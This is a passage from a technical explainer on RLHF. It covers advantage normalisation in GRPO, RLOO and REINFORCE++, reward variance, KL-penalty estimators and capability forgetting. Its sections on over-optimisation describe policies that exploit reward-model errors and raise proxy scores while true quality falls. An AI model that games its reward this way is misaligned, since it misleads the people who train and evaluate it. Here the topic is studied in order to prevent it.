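r_i − mean(all K) = (1 − 1/K) [r_i − mean(the other K − 1)].

GRPO first computes advantages that are all smaller than RLOO's by the same factor; with groups of eight, they are seven eighths the size. The more important difference is that GRPO then divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

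### What ChatGLM's ablation found

Hou and colleagues ran PPO on their 32-billion-parameter model with and without the reference score, keeping the other settings the same. The reward improved similarly in both runs. With the reference score, the reward started near zero, which they credit with stabilising training. They also saw this stabilising effect in the training loss. But the reward starts near zero because the reference score is subtracted from it, so that starting point isn't evidence of stability. They give no benchmark results for the run without the reference score.

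The paper's comparison of KL divergence probably has the two runs the wrong way round. It reports a much smaller rise in KL for the run *without* the reference, "thereby drifting less far from the original SFT model, as expected". But the extra gradient noise in that run should move the policy around without improving it. If the sentence were correct, the reference would have made the policy drift further without earning more reward. That would count against the method, yet the paper lists subtracting a baseline among its main lessons for stable training. The plotted KL curves are a better guide to this result than the sentence.

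The ablation is therefore weak support for the reference answer. The variance calculation, together with the large differences between prompts that Hou and colleagues measured, is a better argument for it.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Many systems also divide rewards or advantages by a standard deviation, so that the size of the updates doesn't depend on the reward model's scale. The usual form, whitening, subtracts the whole batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

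Whitening the raw rewards fixes their scale but leaves the differences between prompts in place. In the writing and maths example, the batch has a standard deviation of about 2.06, so whitening gives the poor poem +0.68 and the good proof −0.68. A PPO system can avoid this by subtracting the critic's predictions before whitening.

The basic version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the KL penalty from the rewards and then normalises them across the batch. It uses no critic and samples one answer per prompt, so it has the problem in the poem example and relies on large batches to average out the noise. For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues also offer a version that samples several answers per prompt, subtracts the group's mean, and then normalises across the batch.

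GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 0, 0.5 and 1, and the answers to another score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The methods treat the two groups very differently:

| Method | Advantages for {0, 0.5, 1} | Advantages for {0.45, 0.5, 0.55} |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 |
| Then divide by the group's standard deviation | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
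| Or divide by the standard deviation of both groups together | −1.72, 0, 1.72 | −0.17, 0, 0.17 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every group of scores the same spread. If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, this discards useful information. A gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference for the better answer and a gap of 0.1 predicts only 52%, but GRPO would train equally hard on both.

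The case for dividing rewards by their spread is that the spread can also be misleading. If the reward model scores good and bad proofs closer together than good and bad poems, the policy will mostly learn poetry. Dividing gives both tasks equal weight. The choice therefore depends on whether a small spread means that the answers are equally good or only that the reward model is less sensitive on that prompt. A developer would have to check this against human labels for each task.

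Hu and colleagues object to the group's standard deviation for another reason. An unusual answer increases the standard deviation of its group and so shrinks its own advantage. In their proof, for a group of four with a true variance of 1, the expected group variance is 0.56 if one answer is exactly average and 1.31 if that answer is two standard deviations above average. The normalised advantage is therefore a biased estimate of the true one. Their definition of bias is strict, since dividing by any constant other than 1 would also count as bias. But a constant only changes the size of the update, whereas the group's standard deviation also changes how much each answer counts relative to the others. A single answer hardly affects the standard deviation of a batch of about 1,000.

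Their further warning that advantages "explode" when all the answers in a group score nearly the same is overstated. The differences shrink along with the standard deviation, and in a group of K answers no normalised advantage can exceed √(K − 1), which is 1.7 for four answers and 2.6 for eight. However, the method can greatly magnify tiny differences, including those that come from errors in the reward model.

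### Tests of normalisation

Hu and colleagues tested four methods on chat. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model that had learned from about 700,000 preference pairs, and measured the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

| Method | Answers per prompt | Baseline | Divides by | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
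| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch mean | Batch's standard deviation | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | Group mean | Group's standard deviation | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | Mean of the other answers | Nothing | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy answer | Greedy answer's score | Nothing | 45.1 | 805 |

REINFORCE++ did as well as GRPO with a quarter as many answers per prompt, and Hu and colleagues conclude that groups are unnecessary for general chat. The variance calculation would favour RLOO, but RLOO scored lowest. Covering more prompts may make up for noisier advantages, or the differences could be due to chance. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a score near 46% has a standard error of about 2 points, and all four results are within about that distance of one another.

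GRPO's reward rose quickly in this test, but so did its KL divergence, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. KL divergence rose less with REINFORCE++. They attribute this to batch-wide normalisation, but the two methods also apply the KL penalty differently, which may explain part of the gap.

On reasoning tasks, their results favour the batch's standard deviation more clearly. In one experiment, they trained on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025. GRPO reached 95.0% on the training problems and 0.0% on the new ones. REINFORCE++, this time with several answers per prompt, reached 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts at each new problem, REINFORCE++ solved 40.0% of them and GRPO 0.4%. The experiment suggests that GRPO memorises a small dataset faster, though chat assistants are trained on far more than 30 prompts. In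 a more realistic test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to use Python to solve maths problems. The version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group mean averaged 24.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Part I* that GRPO's developers recommend normalising by group and REINFORCE++'s developers by batch, while a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the standard deviation altogether. To resolve this conflict, they tested the options in a single framework on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using maths problems at three levels of difficulty. Normalising by group worked reliably at every reward scale they tried. The most robust combination was the group's mean with the batch's standard deviation, as in the second version of REINFORCE++.

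They also found that not dividing by the standard deviation helped when rewards were highly concentrated, as they are on easy problems. If seven of eight answers are correct and each correct answer earns 1, the group's standard deviation is 0.33, and the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.6. In a group with four right and four wrong, every advantage is 1 or −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives lopsided groups as much total weight as balanced ones, so training overemphasises problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy.

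Hu and colleagues cite *Part I* as third-party validation of their method, but Jian Hu co-wrote both papers, so the validation isn't fully independent. They also cite ScaleRL, a larger study that used 16,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL found batch-wide normalisation only slightly better than normalising by group. When Mistral AI trained its Magistral reasoning models, it found little difference between normalising by group, by batch and not at all.

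For open-ended tasks such as writing, Weng and colleagues subtract the group mean from each score and multiply the result by 6, instead of dividing it by the standard deviation. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become advantages of −3, 0 and 3, while scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 become −0.3, 0 and 0.3. This keeps updates about as large as division would typically make them, but doesn't scale up small differences within a group to match large ones. In a preliminary test, leaving out the standard deviation made the reward rise faster and reach a higher peak. The test measured the training reward, so it doesn't show that the answers were better.

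Another of their experiments shows why magnifying small differences is risky. They took 16 fixed answers to each of 100 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and had a language model score each set ten times. An answer's advantage changed sign from one scoring to another 18.6% of the time. Adding programs that check the exact requirements reduced this to 11.8%. When answers are close, the judge's random variation can determine whether one counts as better or worse than average, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies such errors.

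Most of these tests used maths problems with right and wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about chat assistants. On balance, they support using a separate baseline for each prompt when the system samples several answers. Whether to divide the difference between the reward and the baseline, and by what, seems to matter less, unless the answers within many groups have nearly equal scores.

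### Bounding the reward

Bradley-Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, so a single strange answer can get an extreme reward and dominate an update. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports this problem with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and tries limiting the reward. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. An answer 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average gets 0.91, and one 2.5 above gets 0.99, so scoring even higher adds almost nothing.

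They also changed how the system averages the loss. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch gives a 2,000-token answer ten times the weight of a 200-token one. Averaging within each answer first gives both the same weight, which curbed the growth in answer length. All three runs in this test had a small KL penalty:

| Settings, with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Step of the best checkpoint | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
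|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Averaging within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

According to the report, this extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. Bounding the rewards accounts for the last 400 steps, but it isn't clear that they improved the answers. The ordinary score rose by 2.1 points, while the score adjusted for style fell by 0.8. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also fell, from 53.2% to 51.2%. The additional training may have improved the presentation of the answers more than their content.

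With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, none of these measures was necessary. A run with all of them scored 90.0 on Arena-Hard. A run that averaged over all tokens and used no KL penalty or bounding scored 91.0, and slightly more when adjusted for style. This simpler recipe still divides by the group's standard deviation. The developers recommend using the measures only if training becomes unstable. The tests of the two reward models used different policies, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward model's size.

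That division can cause problems when penalties are added to the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a penalty that sets the reward for answers that mix languages to 10 points below the lowest score in the batch. Suppose seven answers to a prompt score between 1 and 2, spread fairly evenly, and an eighth gets −10 for mixing languages. The group's standard deviation rises from about 0.3 to 3.8, and the difference in normalised advantage between the best and worst of the other seven falls from about 3.2 to 0.26. The policy gets a strong signal not to mix languages, but learns little from that group about what makes an answer good.

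### When rewards vary too little

Removing the variation between prompts leaves the variation within them, and training also suffers if there is too little of that. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this problem. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards for one prompt when the answers come from the current policy. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random answers:

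Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²].

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, while reward variance depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the policy is likely to write. A reward model could rank every answer correctly and still produce almost no variance, for example by scoring them all between 0.500 and 0.501.

The gradient shows why this slows learning. It is the average of (r − μ) ∇log π over the policy's answers, where μ is their mean reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

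√Var(r) × √E‖∇log π‖².

When the likely answers all get nearly the same reward, the gradient is therefore close to zero, however well the reward model ranks them.

A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly as the policy changes. Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen when the reward variance is low. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts under the initial policy, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of order

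V^(−1/3).

Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth makes it ten times as long. The bound applies both to the reward model's score and to the true reward it stands for. It also depends on the size of the improvement, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the policy's outputs respond to its parameters. Low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can also be slow when variance is high, because the bound is only a minimum.

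Two further theorems concern the choice of reward model. The first is that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model can succeed if it scores one excellent answer far above all others, because training then moves the policy straight towards that answer. The second is that a reward model that works well for one policy can be very slow for another, because the two policies write different answers.

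The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so they don't account for gradient noise. The two theorems about choosing a reward model also assume a tabular policy, in which every possible answer has its own parameter. In a real language model, answers share parameters, so training on one answer affects others. The theory also leaves out optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge small gradients. It is therefore important to test whether the effect appears in ordinary training.

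### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They relabeled preference pairs with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of pairs. Some pairs contained answers written by the policy they were about to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest contained answers from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale, because doubling every reward would quadruple the variance without making the reward model any better.

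| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with RLOO three times for each reward, making six passes through the prompts each time. Although the squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

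Across the six reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one pass, and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers correlated at −0.51 with the increase in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of that increase, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the negative one is partly a product of the design, because Razin and colleagues built one of the six to have perfect accuracy and very low variance. They note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement. The advantage of high variance was temporary. With longer training, policies trained on the imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse by the true reward as they exploited the reward model's errors.

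In a second experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models. The best reward model differed from one policy to another. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score of the four but the highest reward variance for every policy. Because high variance speeds up learning, policies trained with RM-Gemma-2B had the largest increases in the reward it assigned. They did not reach the highest true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

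The most useful result for a developer may be that taking all of the training pairs from the current policy, rather than none, doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on that policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%. Collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers therefore keeps the reward model accurate and also teaches it to give more widely spread scores to the answers that the policy is now likely to write.

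These results are also relevant to ChatGLM's reward model, whose extra loss term limits the gap between scores. Weighting that term heavily would reduce the variance of scores within each prompt. The developer could scale the scores back up, but that would also magnify any errors in them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the scores for each prompt separately and can magnify errors in the same way.

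### Dropping prompts whose answers score alike

Hou and colleagues remove prompts whose answers get similar reward scores, rather than amplifying the small differences between those scores. Before PPO, the policy writes K answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. If the variance of the scores is below a threshold ε, they drop the prompt from the training set.

The four Beijing itineraries in the DPO example scored 1.1, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2. Their variance is about 0.25, so the prompt would probably stay. A request for the capital of France might produce four nearly identical answers, with scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 and a variance of 0.00005. Training on this prompt would take as much compute per token as training on the itinerary prompt but would teach the policy almost nothing.

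Hou and colleagues don't report K or ε, though both affect which prompts the filter removes. A variance estimated from a few answers is unreliable. If the rewards are normally distributed, the estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 82% for four answers and 37% for 16. With a small K, the filter will remove some useful prompts because the policy happened to write similar answers.

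The filter also treats equally good answers the same way as answers whose differences the reward model fails to detect, such as a wrong step in a proof. In the second case, it removes the prompts on which the reward model is weakest. That may be sensible, since its scores on them would be a poor guide, but it shifts the training set towards tasks such as creative writing, where the reward model separates answers more easily. After PPO, the 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM's AlignBench score rose from 7.45 to 7.92 for writing but went from 5.87 to 5.85 for maths. Hou and colleagues attribute this pattern to the reward model's weakness in reasoning. The filter may have added to it, but they don't report how many prompts it removed from each task.

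A prompt can also have high variance because the reward model scores equally good answers erratically. Such a prompt will pass the filter and add noise to the training. A developer could check for this by having people compare the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for a sample of the prompts that pass.

The right set of prompts also changes during training. A prompt that produced varied answers at the start may produce nearly identical ones after a few hundred updates. With rewards of 0 or 1, if the policy answers a question correctly 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain only correct answers, and every advantage in those groups will be zero. DAPO, a method based on GRPO that *Part I* describes, filters during training instead, dropping groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. The filtering therefore adjusts as the policy changes, but the system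 has to generate the answers before it can discard them.

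## Limiting drift from the starting model

A policy that learns efficiently from the reward model also quickly learns to repeat the reward model's mistakes. The KL penalty limits this by reducing the policy's reward as its output distribution moves away from the starting model's.

For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_0 is

KL(π‖π_0) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_0(y|x)].

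The logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become, and the sum averages this logarithm over the answers the policy now writes. The result, measured in nats, is zero if the policy and the starting model are identical and positive otherwise.

No system can sum over every possible answer, so in practice the penalty uses only the sampled one. The reward becomes

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_0(y|x)],

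where β sets the strength of the penalty. Plan C, the Beijing itinerary from the first section, lost 0.1 this way. If β is 0.05, the logarithm is 2, so the policy has become about 7.4 times as likely as the SFT model to write that plan. Over 300 tokens, this takes an average increase of only 0.7% in each token's probability.

Hou and colleagues use this penalty because the reward model only approximates human preference and can be wrong. They also say it keeps training stable. They don't report their value of β.

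### The best policy under the penalty

The formula for the best possible policy, which the derivation of DPO relied on, is

π*(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting the reward it implies, β log(π*/π_0) + β log Z, into the training objective shows why it is the best:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_0) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only when the policy equals π*.

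So the ideal result of training is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one scores 1 point higher:

| β | Factor by which the better answer's odds rise | Its final probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

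Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. A value of β copied from another pipeline is therefore of little use unless the two reward models' scores have a similar spread.

A weak penalty also lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors on rare answers. Suppose the SFT model writes a bizarre itinerary once in a million answers, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above every other answer. With β at 1, the best policy writes that itinerary about 7 times in a million. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes it 99.8% of the time. PPO may never sample that exact itinerary, but it can move the policy gradually toward it by reinforcing answers that share some of its features.

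### How over-optimisation happens

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the reward model's score after people's real preference for the responses has stopped rising with it. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Random errors in the reward model explain part of the gap between an answer's score and its true quality. If true quality and the reward model's error vary equally across answers, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The other point comes from the reward model's error. But true quality still rises with the score, at half the rate, so random errors alone can't make the answers worse.

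To exploit the reward model's errors, the policy has to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores for length even when answers are far longer than any in its training data and the extra length only annoys people.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of true quality. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90% of those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

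The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- PPO: d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes the later losses. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 6 nats from the starting model. The formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

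For PPO, a was the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a small change in b can move the peak considerably. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.5 for b, the gold score peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to 1.79 after 20 nats.

More preference data also raised the gold score, although proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

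PPO needed a far larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did to achieve the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. A small KL divergence isn't always safe either, because a small, targeted change can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

The experiment doesn't account for labels that misrepresent what people want. Its gold model is correct by definition, but real raters sometimes choose flattery, for example. Because the gold model is also a language model, it may resemble the proxies more than a human judge would. Over-optimisation against real preferences would then be worse than these curves suggest.

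### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond K ≈ log M, further drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats.

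They tested the data half of this formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish sharply, but it doesn't establish the exact curve. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, so the benefit of extra comparisons is hard to separate from the benefit of more varied prompts.

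For ChatGLM's 221,866 comparisons, the KL limit, log M, is about 12 nats. The full theory multiplies M by the share of the data that bears on a given prompt, so if that share is one in a thousand, the limit falls to about 5 nats. Neither figure is suitable as a setting for PPO, which uses KL less efficiently. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, but they didn't test reinforcement learning or use human labels.

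Aouad and colleagues cite work by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which leave out the reward model.

### Estimating KL from samples

ChatGLM's reward estimates the KL divergence from the log probability ratio of a single answer. This estimator, k1, is the simplest of three common ones compared in John Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). With s = π_0(y|x)/π(y|x), the three are k1 = −log s, k2 = ½(log s)² and k3 = s − 1 − log s.

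Take the policy from the table above that writes the better answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference model. The true divergence is 0.111, and the estimators give:

| Estimator | If the policy writes the better answer | If it writes the worse one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.380 | −0.620 | 0.111 |
| k2 | 0.072 | 0.192 | 0.104 |
| k3 | 0.064 | 0.239 | 0.111 |

The k1 estimator of KL divergence is right on average but noisy, and single estimates can be negative even though the true value can't. The k3 estimator is also right on average and varies less, which helps explain its popularity. The k2 estimator is slightly off on average.

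An accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. When the parameters change, the estimate for each answer changes, and so does the frequency with which the policy writes that answer. The full gradient is therefore

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

When the term is in the loss, the system differentiates k but treats the sampled answers as given, so it computes only the first part of the gradient. Putting the term in the reward gives only the second part, because the system then treats k as a fixed score. ChatGLM and InstructGPT put k1 in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

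The difference is easy to calculate for the two-answer policy, using the log-odds of the better answer as its only parameter. The correct push back towards the reference model is then 0.197. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried four of the options below when training Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics:

| Estimator and position | Average push back in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
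|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.197 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.197 | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | 0.231 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.034 | Partial or complete collapse |

Using k1 in the loss adds noise but doesn't restrain the policy, because its gradients average to zero. Using k3 in the reward drives the policy further from the reference model. It penalizes the worse answer, which has already become rare, by 0.239 and the common one by only 0.064, so the rare answer becomes even rarer.

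The k3 loss does restrain the policy, but Tang and Munos (2025) prove in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that it follows the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_0‖π), which they call a bug. The two divergences are nearly equal when the models are close, and the k3 loss did about as well as a correct gradient in their mathematics tests, where the policy drifted little. It made little progress when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a very different 70-billion-parameter one.

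Large drift also makes the k3 loss erratic. If the policy writes the worse answer only once in 22,000 times, k3 has almost no effect until that answer comes up. When it does, the push is about 11,000, compared with about 9 for k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reported similar gradient spikes when applying k3 to whole answers from diffusion language models, a different type of model.

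In Shah and colleagues' tests, using k1 in the reward also produced better models than using k3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, Qwen's relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. Llama's were 16% and 4%. Lowering β helped both methods, so some of the gap may arise because the same β makes one penalty stronger than the other.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical advice, recommends putting the KL term in the reward for now. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, which is to report k3's value but train with k2's gradient. That gradient is correct for a single choice, as in the example. But in a long answer, as Tang and Munos point out, a loss calculated separately for each token ignores that token's effect on later ones. Putting the KL term in the reward can account for this effect.

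All these results assume that the current policy generated the answers. PPO breaks that assumption slightly whenever it makes a second update on the same batch.

### Whether the penalty is needed

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, which saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Jian Hu, 2025) names DAPO as one method without the penalty.

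When a program checks each answer exactly, the penalty may do more harm than good. Suppose the SFT model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct solution earns 1 point. With β at 1, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 2.7, so it solves the problem about 0.3% of the time. Reaching 90% requires a β of about 0.11 or lower. The policy has to move far from the SFT model to become good at this problem, and the penalty grows with that distance. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that lower values of β gave higher scores.

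The checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, so a policy that maximises its score without restraint ends up writing correct solutions. There are exceptions, since a checker that reads only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning, and weak tests can pass faulty code. Maximising a learned reward model's score instead leads the policy to the answers with the highest sum of quality and reward-model error. The further the policy moves, the less informative the reward model's training data is about those answers.

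For learned reward models, the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and that the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, making the reward model's scores more misleading. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a run with a 72-billion-parameter reward model also did slightly better without the penalty and the other stabilising measures.

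*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which doesn't tie the policy to a reference model. With this bonus, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy over-optimised severely at KL divergences that 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached without immediate collapse. Well-tuned runs with a KL penalty stayed close to the reference model.

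These findings are compatible if the benefit comes from staying close to the starting model, whether through a penalty or another method. Early stopping can replace the penalty when the developer knows when to stop, and a strong reward model lets the model drift further before its quality peaks. A developer who doesn't know when to stop and lacks a strong reward model has good reason to keep the penalty. But the penalty alone doesn't preserve every ability, because it is computed only on the prompts used for RLHF.

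The penalty can also help when the reward is exact. Large systems often train on answers generated by a policy several updates old, which can make learning unstable. Shah and colleagues found that using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized such runs when training without a penalty broke down. Their β was only 0.005, far too small to hold the policy near its starting point.

### Other protections

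**Early stopping** needs a measure of quality other than the training reward, which keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse. A developer can save the policy at intervals and have people, or a reward model trained on separate data, compare the saved versions. A developer who checks too rarely may miss the point where quality peaks.

**Reward ensembles** score each response with several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose three models score a sensible itinerary at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a strange one at 0.5, 1.3 and 2.4. The strange itinerary has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.1. Using the lowest score instead ranks the sensible one higher, 1.0 against 0.5. An **uncertainty penalty** subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of 1, the sensible itinerary also ranks higher, 1.02 against 0.62.

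Reward scores have no fixed zero, so the developer first has to bring the reward models in an ensemble to a common level for each prompt. Ensembles also cost more to run, and they miss errors that all the models share. Aouad and colleagues report that ensembles and similar cautious adjustments can reduce over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues, whom they cite, found that ensembles do not eliminate it.

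Bounding the reward, as *Nemotron-Cascade* does, limits how much the policy can gain from any one overrated answer.

**Fresh preference data** corrects the reward model on the answers that the policy has moved towards. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Their formula then predicts an increase of

b d log k

in the final gold score. With the invented values of 1 for a and 0.5 for b, a policy that moves a distance of 4 in one round ends with a gold score of 1.2, already past its peak of 1.36. Two rounds of 2 end at 2.6. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested, and it must fail for very short rounds, since otherwise a developer could raise the score indefinitely by retraining more often.

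## Keeping abilities the model already had

The KL penalty didn't stop ChatGLM from losing some of what it had learned during SFT. Besides the invalid JSON mentioned in the first section, Hou and colleagues report that when asked "who are you?", the SFT model called itself ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant".

When reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model worse at things it could already do, researchers call the loss capability forgetting. It is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gets worse at old tasks as it trains on new ones.

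### Why RLHF damages abilities it doesn't target

A model can lose abilities during RLHF partly because the reward model's score barely depends on some details of a response. An annotator comparing two self-introductions has little reason to prefer the one with a product name, and may not notice a missing comma in JSON. If valid and invalid JSON get the same score, PPO won't correct the policy when training on other prompts makes its JSON worse.

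A small drop in accuracy on each symbol can make many more answers invalid. Suppose an answer contains 60 brackets, quotation marks and commas. If the SFT model gets each one right 99.99% of the time, all 60 are right in 99.4% of answers. If the accuracy for each falls to 99.5%, only 74% of answers are valid.

The other cause is that the training system calculates the KL penalty only on the prompts used for RLHF. Training on those prompts can also greatly change the policy's answers to other prompts, because all answers depend on the same parameters, and the penalty doesn't count those changes. Hou and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but they attribute forgetting to the SFT data and the RLHF data exercising different abilities.

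ChatGLM's prompt filter may have widened the gap. It removes prompts whose answers all get similar scores, and an SFT model that has learned its name will answer "who are you?" nearly the same way every time. The filter would therefore tend to remove the prompts that would have let the KL penalty protect that answer.

Adding JSON prompts to the RLHF set would help only a little, because the KL penalty on them would be small. In the example above, the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is about 0.9 nats per answer. With β at 0.05, this reduces the reward by about 0.04 points, which a slightly more appealing answer would easily offset. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the change breaks anything.

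### Training on example answers during PPO

Hou and colleagues' remedy is to continue some supervised training alongside PPO. At each step, the system updates the policy on its own scored answers and also on a small number of human-written answers to prompts for particular tasks. The combined loss is

L = L_r − λ Σ log π_θ(y|x),

where L_r is the reinforcement learning loss, the sum covers the example prompts x and their answers y, and λ sets the weight of the examples. (The paper writes this weight as β, the letter it also uses for the KL penalty.)

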